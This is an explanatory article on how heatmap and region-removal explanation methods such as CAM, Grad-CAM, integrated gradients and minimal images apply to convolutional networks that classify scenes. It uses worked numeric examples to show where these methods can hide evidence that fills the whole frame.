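# Explaining scene-level classifications in convolutional image networks

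## Scene labels, object labels and the networks trained on them

Scene classification assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of places or settings, such as kitchen, beach or bus station. A scene label covers the whole image, whereas an object label names one main thing in it, such as a dog or a backpack, and everything around that thing counts as background. For most of the past decade, the standard tool for both scene and object classification was the convolutional neural network, a program that learns from labelled photographs which image patterns go with each label. It has millions of learned weights, and nobody can tell from reading them why it classified a particular picture as "kitchen".

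Explanation methods try to show why a network made its prediction. Some produce a heatmap, which gives each part of the image a value for its contribution to the prediction. Others remove a region and record how the prediction changes, or search inside the network for properties that people can name, such as a bed or a wood texture. All of these methods have much more difficulty with scenes than with objects, because a scene often has no particular region that a good explanation should single out.

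### How a convolutional network arrives at a label

The network receives the image as a grid of pixels with three colour values each and passes it through a series of layers. A convolutional layer consists of filters. A filter is a small block of weights that slides across the grid. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and a constant, and sets negative results to zero. If x is the layer's input and wₖ the weights of filter k, then, leaving aside the size of the steps in which the filter moves, the value at position (i, j) is

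Aₖ(i, j) = max(0, bₖ + Σ wₖ(u, v, m) · x(i + u, j + v, m)),

where the sum runs over the positions (u, v) inside the filter and over the input channels m (the three colours, in the first layer). The grid of values Aₖ is the filter's feature map. It is high wherever the image contains the pattern that the filter matches, for instance an edge at a certain slant. A filter together with its feature map is a unit. Filters in later layers work on the feature maps of the layer before, so they respond to combinations of simpler patterns and to larger patches of the image. Between some of the layers the network also pools: it keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood of a feature map, which shrinks the map and discards exact positions while preserving rough ones.

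AlexNet, a network from 2012 on which much of the early work on scenes rests, has 96 units in its first layer, each with a feature map of 55 by 55 values. Its fifth convolutional layer has 256 units with maps of 13 by 13, and pooling cuts these to 6 by 6. Two fully connected layers follow, fc6 and fc7, with 4,096 units each. A unit there takes in every position at once and has a single value instead of a map, so information about where something was in the image survives only implicitly. The last layer computes a class score for each label c as a weighted sum of the values h(k) that reach it:

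S(c) = b(c) + Σ w(c, k) · h(k).

The network then turns the scores into probabilities by dividing exp S(c) by the sum of the exponentials of all the class scores. Explanations usually concern the class score, because a class's probability also changes when another class's score does.

GoogLeNet, the first of the Inception networks (which run filters of several sizes side by side), instead averages each of its 1,024 final feature maps over the whole grid and computes the class scores from the averages. In a map of 7 by 7 values, a response of 1 at all 49 positions gives the same average as a response of 49 at one position and 0 elsewhere. A texture that fills the frame can therefore raise a class score as much as one small, distinctive object.

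### The datasets

Most current scene labels come from the SUN (Scene UNderstanding) database. Its makers selected English terms from WordNet, a lexical database, that could complete a phrase such as "I am in a place"; after merging synonyms, they had about 900 categories. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues reused that list in *Places* (2016). They queried image search engines with each scene name combined with 696 adjectives ("messy", "sunny") and paid online workers to accept or reject the results, which left over 10 million photographs in 434 categories. Places205 and Places365 are subsets of this collection. Quattoni and Torralba had published a set of 67 categories for indoor scenes alone in *Recognizing Indoor Scenes* (2009). This set, known as MIT Indoor 67, includes office and dining room.

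ImageNet is the usual source of object labels. The full database holds more than 14 million images, but networks normally train on a subset with 1,000 categories. The sizes below come from the Places paper and a survey by Zeng, Liao and colleagues (2021), *Deep Learning for Scene Classification*.

| Dataset | What the labels name | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places205 | scenes | about 2.5 million | 205 |
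| Places365-Standard | scenes | 1.8 million for training | 365 |
| SUN397 | scenes | 108,754 | 397 |
| MIT Indoor 67 | indoor scenes | 15,620 | 67 |
| ImageNet, usual training subset | mostly objects | about 1.3 million | 1,000 |

Even when the two kinds of dataset share a word, its meaning can differ. "Elevator" is an object in ImageNet, but in Places it may be an elevator door, interior or lobby, depending on where the photographer stood.

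Researchers use ADE20K and Broden when they need labels that show where things are in an image, which class labels do not. ADE20K contains about 25,600 images, according to *Places in the Wild* (Greene, 2026). Annotators outlined the objects in them and, for many objects, the parts. Broden (short for "broadly and densely labelled") merges ADE20K with several other collections, so its labels also cover materials, textures and colours. Broden labels most of these concepts pixel by pixel, but its scene labels apply to whole images because there was nothing smaller to outline.

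### What a scene label can depend on

A diagnostic object is one whose presence is strong evidence for a scene label, as a bed is for bedroom. An office photograph usually contains several, such as a desk, a monitor and a swivel chair. Dining rooms and restaurants both have tables and chairs, so telling them apart depends partly on whether there is one table in the middle of the room or many in rows. A desert scene may contain no objects, but it can be identified by the texture and colour of the sand, the low horizon and the openness of the view. These are global properties, which belong to the whole image rather than to any single object.

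Quattoni and Torralba drew this distinction before convolutional networks became dominant. They argued that corridors are well described by their spatial layout, and bookstores by the objects in them. Part of their evidence came from Gist, a method that summarises an entire image in a few hundred numbers without identifying any object. On an older set of fifteen scene categories, a classifier that used only Gist was right for 78.1% of outdoor images and 62.9% of indoor ones. For the 67 indoor categories, they built a model that combined Gist with comparisons of local regions, and it did better than either source of information alone. One version of the model still recognised only 38.1% of corridors, 16.7% of dining rooms and none of the offices in the test set. The figures for single classes are rough because each class had 80 training images and only about 20 test images. The features were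 also weak by later standards. In 2016, features from a convolutional network trained on Places205 gave almost 80% accuracy on the same dataset. The early results do make it plausible that layout is more useful for recognising corridors than for recognising offices.

Scenes do not divide neatly into outdoor ones recognised by their global properties and indoor ones recognised by their objects. Greene photographed 810 real locations from one spot each, turning the camera in steps of five degrees, and had CLIP (a model that matches images with text) choose a scene label for every view. She then measured how much the labels varied within a location, in bits of entropy, where zero means that every view received the same label. She notes that a forest is evident from nearly every direction, while a library may be recognisable from only some. On average, however, outdoor locations varied slightly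 more than indoor ones (2.36 bits against 2.15), and natural landscapes did not differ significantly from the rest. Fabric stores, which are indoor, were the most uniform category at 0.15 bits, presumably because bolts of cloth fill the view in every direction and are repeated often enough to act as a texture.

The arrangement of a scene is harder to specify. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, treat a scene as a set of objects in a loose layout. The parts of a face have nearly fixed positions, whereas the bed, lamp and side table of a bedroom can stand almost anywhere. On that view, a list of objects would explain much of a scene label, but many scenes share their objects. Zeng and colleagues give the example of archive, bookstore and library, which all have rows of shelves and a similar general layout. Citing shelves to explain a library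 label may well identify something the network used, but it doesn't explain why the label was library and not bookstore.

### The missing target region

Suppose a network labels a photograph "dog" and a heatmap method marks the parts of the image that mattered. Someone can trace the dog and measure how much of the heatmap falls inside the outline. This check is imperfect, because an accurate heatmap would score badly if the network had relied on the grass, but everyone at least agrees on where the dog is. For the label "desert", the region to trace is the whole photograph, so any heatmap, even a random one, would get a perfect score.

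One could test an explanation of a "dining room" classification against the outlines of the table and chairs in ADE20K. This assumes in advance which evidence the network should have used. If the network relied on the lamp over the table or the proportions of the room instead, the test would count a correct explanation as a mistake.

*Semantic-Aware Scene Recognition* (López-Cifuentes, Escudero-Viñolo and colleagues, 2019) compares heatmaps from three networks for a photograph of a kitchen. The first network used the colour image, and its heatmap concentrated on the centre of the picture. The second received only a map of which object occupied each pixel, and its heatmap centred mainly on the oven. The third combined the two, and its heatmap covered the oven, the stove and the cabinets. The combined network's heatmap looks the most sensible to a person, and the paper presents the shift towards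 such objects as an advantage of the design, which it may be. But the photograph can't show which heatmap is correct, because each comes from a different network and a kitchen has no outline to compare them against. The first heatmap could be accurate if that network did use the centre of the image.

The labels add to the difficulty. While building Places, Zhou and colleagues found 53 pairs of categories that workers kept confusing, such as canyon and mountain, or pond and lake, and collected another round of judgements to separate them. Some photographs show a gradual transition from field to forest, and others contain several settings at once. For one validation image labelled "aquarium", the network's five highest-scoring classes were all places to eat. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the usual measure, top-1 accuracy (the share of images for which the highest-scoring class matches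 the single recorded label), may be ill-defined for many scene categories. Their best network on Places365, a VGG network, ranked the recorded label first for 55.2% of test images and in the top five for 85.0%.

This may also partly explain why bigger convolutional networks helped so little. López-Cifuentes and colleagues point out that DenseNet-161 has about twenty times as many layers as AlexNet but was only 2.9 percentage points more accurate on Places365. They attribute the small gain to unrelated scene classes sharing objects. Either way, an explanation of an apparent error has to allow that the network's answer may also correctly describe the place.

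### One architecture, two training sets

The 2014 paper by Zhou and colleagues offers a fairly direct comparison of how scene and object labels affect what a network learns, because it used two copies of the AlexNet architecture and changed only the training data. ImageNet-CNN was trained on 1.3 million images in 1,000 ImageNet object categories, and Places-CNN on 2.4 million images in the 205 scene categories of Places205. Places-CNN reached 50.0% top-1 accuracy on scenes. A new linear classifier trained on ImageNet-CNN's unchanged features reached 40.8% on the same images.

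The gap of 9.2 points slightly overstates the scene-trained network's advantage, because all its layers had adapted to this task with more images. In 2016, Zhou and colleagues compared the two kinds of network more fairly. Using AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG, they kept the features fixed and trained a new linear classifier on each of eight datasets, none of which had been used to train either network. The scene-trained features did better on all four scene datasets with every architecture. With GoogLeNet, for example, features from Places205 gave 57.0% on SUN397 and features from ImageNet gave 43.9%. On Caltech256, a set of object categories, the ImageNet features did better by a wider margin, 75.2% against 39.3%. A VGG network trained on ImageNet and Places365 together came close to the best result on SUN397 and had the highest average over the eight datasets.

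In the 2014 paper, Zhou and colleagues also ran a simple experiment to find where in the network the difference arises. They passed about 100,000 ImageNet photographs and 108,000 scene photographs from SUN through both networks. For each layer, they added up each image's activations and picked the 100 images with the largest totals. If a layer responded equally to both sets, about 48 of the 100 would come from ImageNet. At pool2, an early pooling layer, the ImageNet counts were 55 for the object-trained network and 47 for the scene-trained one. The two networks began to diverge clearly at the fourth convolutional layer, and at fc7, the last layer before the class scores, the counts were 78 and 24.

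So the early layers, which respond to edges, colours and simple textures, differ little between the networks, which specialise mainly in the later layers. The measure is crude. It sums a whole layer into one number and uses only the 100 most extreme of some 208,000 images. The ImageNet photographs also came from the collection used to train one of the networks, so familiarity with their style may account for some of the 78. Nor does the measure show what the late units respond to. In the same paper, Zhou and colleagues found that many of these units detect single objects, even in the network that was never given object labels.

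Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other, have overtaken these networks as the most accurate scene classifiers. *DINOv3* (2025) reports accuracies of 64.6% to 71.3% on Places205 for linear classifiers trained on the fixed features of nine vision transformers. *Topology-Aware Vision Transformers for Enhanced Scene Recognition* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.58% on MIT Indoor 67.

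## Heatmaps for a label that covers the whole image

Some heatmap methods use the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, which are coarse but close to the class score in the network. Others calculate how the score depends on each pixel. The formulas are the same for object and scene labels, but they work differently on compact evidence, such as a bed, than on evidence that fills the frame.

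### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping (CAM). It applies to networks that, like GoogLeNet, compute the class scores from the averages of the final feature maps. With Z positions in each map (49 for a map of 7 by 7), the class score is

S(c) = b(c) + Σₖ w(c, k) · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j).

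The order of the two sums makes no difference to the result. Adding up the units first, separately at each position, gives

S(c) = b(c) + (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ M_c(i, j), where M_c(i, j) = Σₖ w(c, k) · Aₖ(i, j).

M_c is the class activation map for class c. Its average is the class score, apart from the constant b(c), which Zhou and colleagues set to zero. For this kind of network, CAM therefore shows exactly how much each position of the last grid added to the score. The familiar coloured picture is this map enlarged to the size of the photograph and laid over it.

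Each class has its own weights, so one photograph gives a different map for each class. For a picture of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the rounded top, and the map for "palace" covered the flat part below.

Zhou and colleagues also compared average pooling with max pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each feature map. They argue that averaging encourages a network to respond to the full extent of an object, because every low value reduces the average. With max pooling, a texture that fills the image scores no higher than a small patch with the same peak responses.

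CAM does not work directly on AlexNet or VGG because fully connected layers separate their feature maps from the class scores. Zhou and colleagues removed those layers, added a convolutional layer and average pooling, and trained the networks further. On ImageNet, this raised VGG's top-1 error from 31.2% to 33.4% and AlexNet's from 42.6% to 51.1%, although a version of AlexNet with two more convolutional layers reduced the error to 44.9%. The resulting heatmaps explain the altered networks, which may not use the same evidence as the originals.

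### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, avoids the retraining. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the weights w(c, k) with numbers that one can calculate for almost any convolutional network. The gradient ∂S(c)/∂Aₖ(i, j) is the rate at which the class score changes when the value of unit k at position (i, j) increases slightly. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions to get one weight per unit:

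α(c, k) = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S(c)/∂Aₖ(i, j).

It then forms the weighted sum of the feature maps and sets negative results to zero:

L_c(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ α(c, k) · Aₖ(i, j)).

In a network with average pooling, the gradient is w(c, k)/Z at every position, so α(c, k) is also w(c, k)/Z. Grad-CAM then gives the CAM map divided by Z, with negative values set to zero. The division doesn't change the displayed heatmap, because software rescales the map before displaying it.

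With fully connected layers, the equivalence no longer holds. The weights then describe the network's behaviour only near one image, and the map may not add up to the class score. Averaging the gradients can also remove evidence about layout. Suppose a unit responds to expanses of blue, and the network has learned that blue at the top of a picture favours "desert" while blue at the bottom counts against it. If the gradient is +1 across the upper half and −1 across the lower half, the average is zero, and the unit disappears from the heatmap even though the blue sky raised the score.

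### Methods that give each pixel a value

The oldest of these methods uses the gradient of the class score with respect to the image. For an image x, the value of pixel i is

Gᵢ(x) = ∂S(c)/∂xᵢ.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) turned these values into a saliency map, usually called the plain or "vanilla" gradient. The values measure how sensitive the score is to a small change in a pixel, not how much the pixel contributed. In a photograph of a library with hundreds of books, altering one book may hardly affect the score because all the others remain.

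Plain gradient maps look speckled. *SmoothGrad* (2017) reduces the speckle by adding random noise to the image n times and averaging the resulting maps:

(1/n) Σₘ Gᵢ(x + εₘ), with each εₘ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

According to a review, *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), σ is usually 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. It is still uncertain whether the speckle reflects real features of the network or only a limitation of the method, according to *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025). If it reflects real features, smoothing makes the picture easier to read by removing part of the explanation.

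Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), compares the image with a baseline x′, such as a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line between them:

Iᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ Gᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

The values for all the pixels sum to the difference between the class scores of the image and the baseline (*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, 2018). The method's inventors derived it from general requirements on attributions and claimed that no other method met them, but later work found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four other sets of requirements, each of which only this method meets within a particular class of methods. The method still has a problem with dark scenes. If the baseline is black, xᵢ − x′ᵢ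 is zero for every black pixel, so a black night sky gets no importance even if the darkness was the network's main evidence.

Guided backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), computes the gradient backwards through the network and sets negative gradients to zero at every layer that discards negative values. The resulting maps are sharp but depend little on the class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps for the two animals were nearly identical. Such a map is unlikely to help explain why a network chose "library" over "bookstore". Selvaraju's group combined guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM by multiplying the two maps position by position, and called the result Guided Grad-CAM. The combined map is specific to a class but blank wherever the Grad-CAM map is blank.

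### Evidence that fills the frame

An invented example shows how a heatmap can lose half of the evidence for a scene label. A network classifies a photograph as "bedroom" using two units, each with a 2-by-2 feature map. Unit 1 responds strongly to a bed in the top left corner, and unit 2 responds weakly to walls, which are visible everywhere. Both units have a weight of 1 for "bedroom", and the constant b(c) is zero.

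| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 (bed) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit 2 (walls) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CAM | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| CAM rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Each unit adds 1 to a class score of 2, so the bed and the walls matter equally. The CAM map still contains both contributions. The last row applies the common rescaling (M − min M)/(max M − min M). Subtracting the minimum leaves only the bed, so anyone looking at the picture would conclude that the network had ignored the walls.

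The loss doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. A unit that responds equally everywhere adds the same amount to every cell, and the subtraction removes that amount. If the walls had a weight of 100, they would supply 100 points of a class score of 101, and the rescaled picture would be the same. When b(c) is zero and every cell is positive, the share of the score that the subtraction removes is the map's lowest value divided by its average. This share is one half in the table and 99% with the larger weight. Researchers could report it next to a heatmap with almost no extra computation.

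Rescaling distorts heatmaps for object labels less than those for scene labels. A photograph of a dog on a lawn will often have some cells that contribute almost nothing to "dog", so the lowest value is near zero and subtracting it changes little. In a scene, every cell may contribute, so subtracting the lowest value can remove evidence spread across the whole image. A real wall or sand texture is never perfectly even, so some of its contribution would survive as a faint pattern, but the error always makes compact objects stand out and texture, colour and openness fade.

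Dividing by the highest value without subtracting the lowest would keep the walls in the heatmap, but only at 0.2, compared with 1 for the bed. A threshold can still remove them. To draw boxes around objects, Zhou and colleagues kept only the cells above 20% of the maximum, which would narrowly exclude the wall cells.

The same bias can affect lists of important objects. Zhou and colleagues took 4,675 fully annotated photographs from ten SUN scene categories and trained linear scene classifiers on features from a network trained to recognize objects. They then identified the annotated objects that most often overlapped with the high-value regions of the CAM maps. These objects were often indicative of the scene, which is somewhat reassuring. But the procedure could return only objects that annotators had outlined, and it relied on the high-value regions, where compact objects have an advantage.

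### Position and resolution

For a 224 by 224 pixel input, each cell of a 7 by 7 map covers a square 32 pixels wide. In a 14 by 14 map, such as the one from VGG's last convolutional layer, each square is 16 pixels wide. Enlarging the map blends neighbouring cells into smooth blobs, which look more precise than the underlying values. A blob over a bookcase can't show whether the network responded to the spines of the books, the edges of the shelves or the wood.

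A high value at some position also does not prove that the evidence was there, because a cell's value can be affected by anything in its receptive field, which may cover a large region of the image. *See More for Scene*, by Chen, Song and colleagues (2021), gives the theoretical width of this field as 427 pixels for ResNet-50 and 2,071 for DenseNet-121, both much wider than the image. In practice a cell's value depends mainly on a smaller, effective area. The paper's supplement compares this area in five architectures and reports that it was generally larger after training on Places365 than after training on ImageNet, although the difference was small in ResNet-50. That fits with scene labels depending on things that are far apart, but a larger effective area also makes a bright spot a less reliable guide to where the evidence is.

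The edges of the image are another difficulty. Convolutional layers usually pad their input with zeros so that filters can be applied there, but Seong, Hyun and Kim (2019) point out in *FOSNet* that this makes responses near the boundary less accurate. In a 7 by 7 map, 24 of the 49 cells lie on the boundary. An object photograph often has its subject in the middle, whereas a scene's floor, ceiling and sky extend to the edges. When Seong and colleagues corrected for the padding, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on Places365 rose slightly, from 54.4% to 54.7%.

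### Evidence against a class

The last step of Grad-CAM discards negative values. Selvaraju and colleagues justify this by arguing that positions with negative values probably belong to other classes in the image. This is sensible for a photograph of a cat and a dog, where the evidence against "cat" is likely to come from the dog. It is less convincing for a scene, because every position is part of the same scene and a negative value may be a reason to doubt the label.

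Suppose the invented bedroom also contains a window in the bottom right, with a car outside. A third unit responds to the car with a value of 3 in that cell and 0 elsewhere, and its weight for "bedroom" is −1. The class score falls from 2 to 1.25, and the bottom right cell of the CAM map falls from 1 to −2. Grad-CAM sets that cell to zero, so the heatmap doesn't show that the car counted against the label. Zero is now the lowest value in the map, so rescaling subtracts nothing, and the two remaining wall cells, which were blank without the car, appear at 0.2.

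In a later version of their paper, Selvaraju and colleagues ranked the units of a VGG-16 network trained on Places365 by their Grad-CAM weights for the class "book-store". Units that respond to books and shelves had high positive weights, and units for sky, road, water and cars had strongly negative ones. Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a second kind of map, made by reversing the sign of the gradients, which highlights regions whose removal should make the network more confident. Such a map would reveal the car outside the bedroom window.

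Neither map would show that something is missing from a scene. In a photograph of a bookstore, the sky unit presumably has a value near zero, so multiplying it by its weight adds almost nothing to either map. Yet the lack of sky may be much of why "book-store" scored higher than "street". People can easily give such a reason in words ("it's indoors"), but it has no location that a heatmap could colour.

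For two classes that share their objects, it helps to subtract one CAM map from the other before any rescaling:

M_library(i, j) − M_bookstore(i, j) = Σₖ [w(library, k) − w(bookstore, k)] · Aₖ(i, j).

The average of this map equals the difference between the two class scores, apart from constants. Shelves that support both labels equally cancel out. The map has to keep its negative values because they mark the evidence for "bookstore".

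### Labels without a dominant object

Work on explaining classifiers commonly assumes that an image's label matches a single dominant object. In *Deep Visual City Recognition Visualization*, Shi, Khademi and van Gemert (2019) reject this assumption for labels that name places. Their networks decided whether a street photograph came from Tokyo or Pittsburgh. Neither label corresponds to an object, many kinds of object occur in both cities, and nobody knew beforehand which objects would distinguish them. The researchers therefore did not measure a heatmap's overlap with an outlined object or check whether its highest point fell inside one, which are two common ways to evaluate heatmaps.

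They trained four networks on about 76,000 images per city, all with test accuracies above 98%. They made a Grad-CAM map for each test image, rescaled it to run from 0 to 1 and kept the region above a threshold. A second network, trained on ADE20K, labelled every pixel with one of 150 object classes. For each city and object, Shi and colleagues then computed

R = (pixels of the object inside the kept regions) / (all pixels of the object in that city's images).

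Skyscrapers and ground stood out only for Pittsburgh, and signboards and fences only for Tokyo. These are plausible answers, and nobody had to decide in advance what the networks should have used. The size of R is harder to interpret, because if the kept regions covered a random 60% of every image, R would be about 0.6 for every object. Only the differences between objects are therefore informative. For Tokyo, the two deeper networks scored higher than the shallow ones on all the objects. Shi and colleagues take this to mean that the deeper networks' features are more interpretable, but larger kept regions would also raise the scores.

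The heatmaps also varied greatly between networks that were almost equally accurate. VGG11 and ResNet18 classified 99.98% and 99.96% of the images correctly, yet their rescaled maps for the same image differed by an average of 0.43 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Retraining the same architecture from a different random start changed the maps by 0.23 to 0.27. Street photographs probably contain far more evidence than a network needs to tell two cities apart, so different networks may have used different parts of it. Rescaling might also have magnified small differences. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but either is a reason not to treat a single network's heatmap as a description of how Tokyo differs from Pittsburgh.

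Seong and colleagues went further and built the nature of scene labels into the training of their network, FOSNet. They assume that "sceneness" spreads over the whole image: if one divides a photograph of a baseball field into nine parts, all nine show a baseball field. They divide the image into a 7 by 7 grid, compute the scores of all the classes for each cell, and add a penalty to the training objective. The penalty, which they call scene coherence loss, is the average of

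[o(c, p) − o(c, q)]²

over all classes c and all pairs of neighbouring cells p and q, where o(c, p) is the score of class c in cell p. These scores are the values of the CAM map plus the constant b(c), which cancels in the subtraction. Training with the penalty therefore amounts to flattening the network's CAM maps.

On Places365, the penalty raised top-1 accuracy from 54.4% to 54.9% with ResNet-18 and from 55.9% to 56.3% with ResNet-50. With ten times the weight on the penalty, ResNet-18's accuracy fell to 53.8%. The highlighted areas in the CAM heatmaps also grew, and Seong and colleagues conclude that the network now uses regions it would otherwise have ignored. The gain in accuracy gives that conclusion some support, but the heatmaps add little because the penalty acts on them directly and would make them more even whether or not the network used new evidence.

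A scene label covers the whole image, but some parts of the image give little evidence for it. A patch of blank wall in a bedroom photograph, for example, hardly favours "bedroom" over "office". In a related experiment, Chen and colleagues compared training on crops that each covered 76% of the image with training on crops of random size, from 8% to 100%. With ResNet-18, the random crops improved accuracy on ImageNet from 68.8% to 69.9% but made almost no difference on Places365 (54.4% against 54.3%). Chen and colleagues suggest that many small patches are difficult to recognise as scenes.

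### How much of the image a scene-trained network responds to

Chen and colleagues also tried to measure whether scene-trained networks respond to more of an image than object-trained ones. They averaged the feature maps of the last convolutional layer over all units and marked the positions where the resulting map was above its mean. They call the marked region the focus area and its share of the image the coverage ratio. On the combined validation images of Places365 and ImageNet, networks trained on Places365 had a higher mean and median coverage ratio than networks trained on ImageNet, with both ways of cropping. The results varied little across three repeat runs with ResNet-18.

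The difference seems real, but the coverage ratio is a less direct measure than its name suggests. It uses no class weights, so it shows where units respond but not which responses raised the predicted class's score. Its threshold is the map's own mean, so it also changes from map to map. In the bedroom example before the car appears, the averaged map is 2.5 in the bed's cell and 0.5 in the other three, with a mean of 1. Only the bed's cell exceeds the mean, so the ratio is 25%, although the wall unit responds everywhere. An even map would have no position above its mean and a ratio of zero. The ratio therefore depends on how uneven the responses are, and it too can miss evidence that fills the frame.

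To enlarge the focus area, Chen and colleagues used CAM during training. They rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1, erased the parts of the image above a threshold, and trained the network to give the erased image the same label and similar probabilities as the original. The accuracy of five networks on Places365 rose by 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points, with ResNet-34 going from 54.8% to 56.2%. On ImageNet, ResNet-18 lost 0.4 points. These results are better evidence of a difference between scenes and objects than the coverage ratios, because they don't depend on how one draws or thresholds a map. A scene apparently still contains enough evidence for its label after the most prominent parts are erased, whereas erasing them from an image of an object may remove the object itself.

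However, classifiers with larger focus areas were not reliably more accurate. Chen and colleagues found no linear relation between the average size of the focus area and accuracy, and the version of their method that enlarged the area most was not the most accurate. The supplement includes a photograph of a corridor that the original network misclassified as a sauna. After the new training, the coverage ratio for this image rose from 0.461 to 0.531, and the network classified it correctly. For a photograph of a candy store, the ratio rose from 0.475 to 0.536, but the new network's focus area included the contents of the shelves, and the label changed from the correct one to "clothing store".

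## Removing regions and objects from a scene

The heatmap methods above calculate importance from values inside the network. Removal methods change the photograph instead: they take out a region, run the network again and record how the prediction moves. If x is the image and x∖R is the same image with something else in place of region R, the effect of R on the label c is

E(R) = p(c | x) − p(c | x∖R),

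where p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to c. Some versions use the class score instead.

Removing a region directly tests its effect on the prediction and needs no access to the network's weights. For scenes, the results are hard to interpret. A scene often contains redundant evidence, so removing one piece may not change the prediction. Whatever fills the removed area can also affect the prediction.

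### Minimal images

Zhou and colleagues (2014) removed parts of photographs to find how little of a scene their scene-trained network, Places-CNN, needed to classify it correctly. They started with a correctly classified photograph and divided it into segments by its edges and regions. At each step, they deleted the remaining segment whose removal lowered the correct class score least, until the network changed its label. The minimal image is roughly the picture just before the label changed. With 50 segments, trying every remaining segment at every step takes at most 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275 runs of the network.

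The minimal images usually contained the bed in bedrooms and the paintings in art galleries. To quantify this, Zhou and colleagues repeated the procedure on photographs from the SUN database in which annotators had outlined the objects, and used those objects as the segments.

| Scene label | Objects in the minimal images, with the share of cases |
|---|---|
| Bedroom | bed 87%, wall 28%, window 21% |
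| Art gallery | paintings 81%, pictures 58% |
| Amusement park | carousel 75%, ride 64%, roller coaster 50% |
| Bookstore | bookcase 96%, books 68%, shelves 67% |

The network was never given object labels, yet the same objects survived strikingly often. Size may contribute, since deleting a large segment changes more of the picture, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A wall often covers more of a bedroom photograph than the bed does, and walls survived in only 28% of cases.

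The exact percentages are less reliable. The annotated set had 8,220 photographs for 205 categories, or about 40 per category, and the procedure could use only those the network classified correctly. If the percentages are shares of all bedrooms, they also depend on how common each object is. Nearly every bedroom photograph shows a wall, but many show no window, so windows may have survived more than 21% of the time in photographs that had one.

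A minimal image shows that the remaining parts are sufficient for the label, but the network may still have used the removed parts when classifying the original. The label can also stay the same when the class score falls a lot, as long as no other class overtakes it. In related work, An, Lai and Han use "if-then" rules that hold for images close to the original, and search for a minimal sufficient condition with a method they call dynamic ablation.

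The procedure suits bedrooms better than deserts. A program might divide a stretch of sand into twenty segments, any one of which is enough for the network to label the scene a desert. The minimal image would then be a single patch of sand, which would show that the texture is sufficient, but the position of the patch would mean nothing. The procedure also can't remove openness or layout on its own, because neither corresponds to a particular segment.

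A network may need several objects at once to recognize some scenes. *What do We Learn by Semantic Scene Understanding for Remote Sensing imagery* (2017) describes a GoogLeNet trained on 22 classes of aerial photographs. The researchers covered some of the objects in the photographs and concluded that a single object is not enough to represent such a scene, although a few classes, such as "center", depend largely on one building. The test used only 72 images, about three per class, so it provides little evidence about any particular class.

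### Attribution by semantic class

A minimal image explains one prediction, but removing the same kind of region or object from many photographs can show what a network relies on in general.

An image with an object label divides naturally into the object and its context, a division that a scene label doesn't allow. *Lost in Context* (2024) applied several attribution methods to photographs divided in this way and found that in correctly classified images most of the attribution fell on the object.

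Attribution by semantic class divides the photograph into many named parts instead. Annotators, or a second network trained for the purpose, label every pixel as floor, sky, bed and so on. For each of these semantic classes, one removes or perturbs all the regions that belong to it and averages the effect over a dataset. For scene label c, semantic class q and N images,

A(c, q) = (1/N) Σₙ [p(c | xₙ) − p(c | xₙ∖R_q)],

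where R_q covers every pixel of class q in image n. López-Cifuentes, Escudero-Viñolo and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing the Effect of Semantic Classes in the Attribution of Scene Recognition*, and Escudero-Viñolo, Bescós and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing a scene recognition model by identifying the effect of input features*, developed this kind of analysis for scene recognition models.

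The approach avoids some of the problems with heatmaps. Floor, wall and sky each get a number, just as a bed does, and rescaling cannot erase that number. The approach also handles repeated objects, because it removes all the books in a library together.

Averages can hide large effects, however. Suppose sky is visible in 50 of 1,000 photographs, and removing it lowers the probability of the label by 0.40 in each. The average effect is 0.02 over all the images and 0.40 over those that contain sky. The first average measures how much the network depends on sky across the dataset, and the second measures how much it does when sky is present. Effects of opposite sign can also cancel. If removing people raises the probability of "street" in half the photographs and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, the average effect is zero even though every prediction changed.

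Filling a large region such as a floor with grey hides whether it is carpet or tile, but its outline still shows the shape of the room. If the prediction changes, the cause may be the missing material or the unnatural grey area. If the prediction doesn't change, the network may still have used the outline.

*Introspection in Learned Semantic Scene Graph Localisation* (2025) describes a related experiment on a network that recognises places from scene graphs, in which nodes stand for objects. The paper removes all the nodes of one class, measures the change in performance and divides it by how often the class occurs. Removing nodes still leaves an ordinary graph, whereas removing a region from a photograph leaves a hole that ordinary photographs don't have.

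### When two objects carry the same evidence

Removing a whole semantic class deals with repeated books, but not with different objects that support the same label. Suppose a photograph shows a bed and a wardrobe, and a network gives these probabilities for "bedroom":

| What is visible | Probability of "bedroom" |
|---|---|
| Bed and wardrobe | 0.90 |
| Bed alone | 0.85 |
| Wardrobe alone | 0.80 |
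| Neither | 0.10 |

Removing the bed lowers the probability by 0.10, and removing the wardrobe lowers it by 0.05, but removing both lowers it by 0.80. Anyone who tested the objects only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered much.

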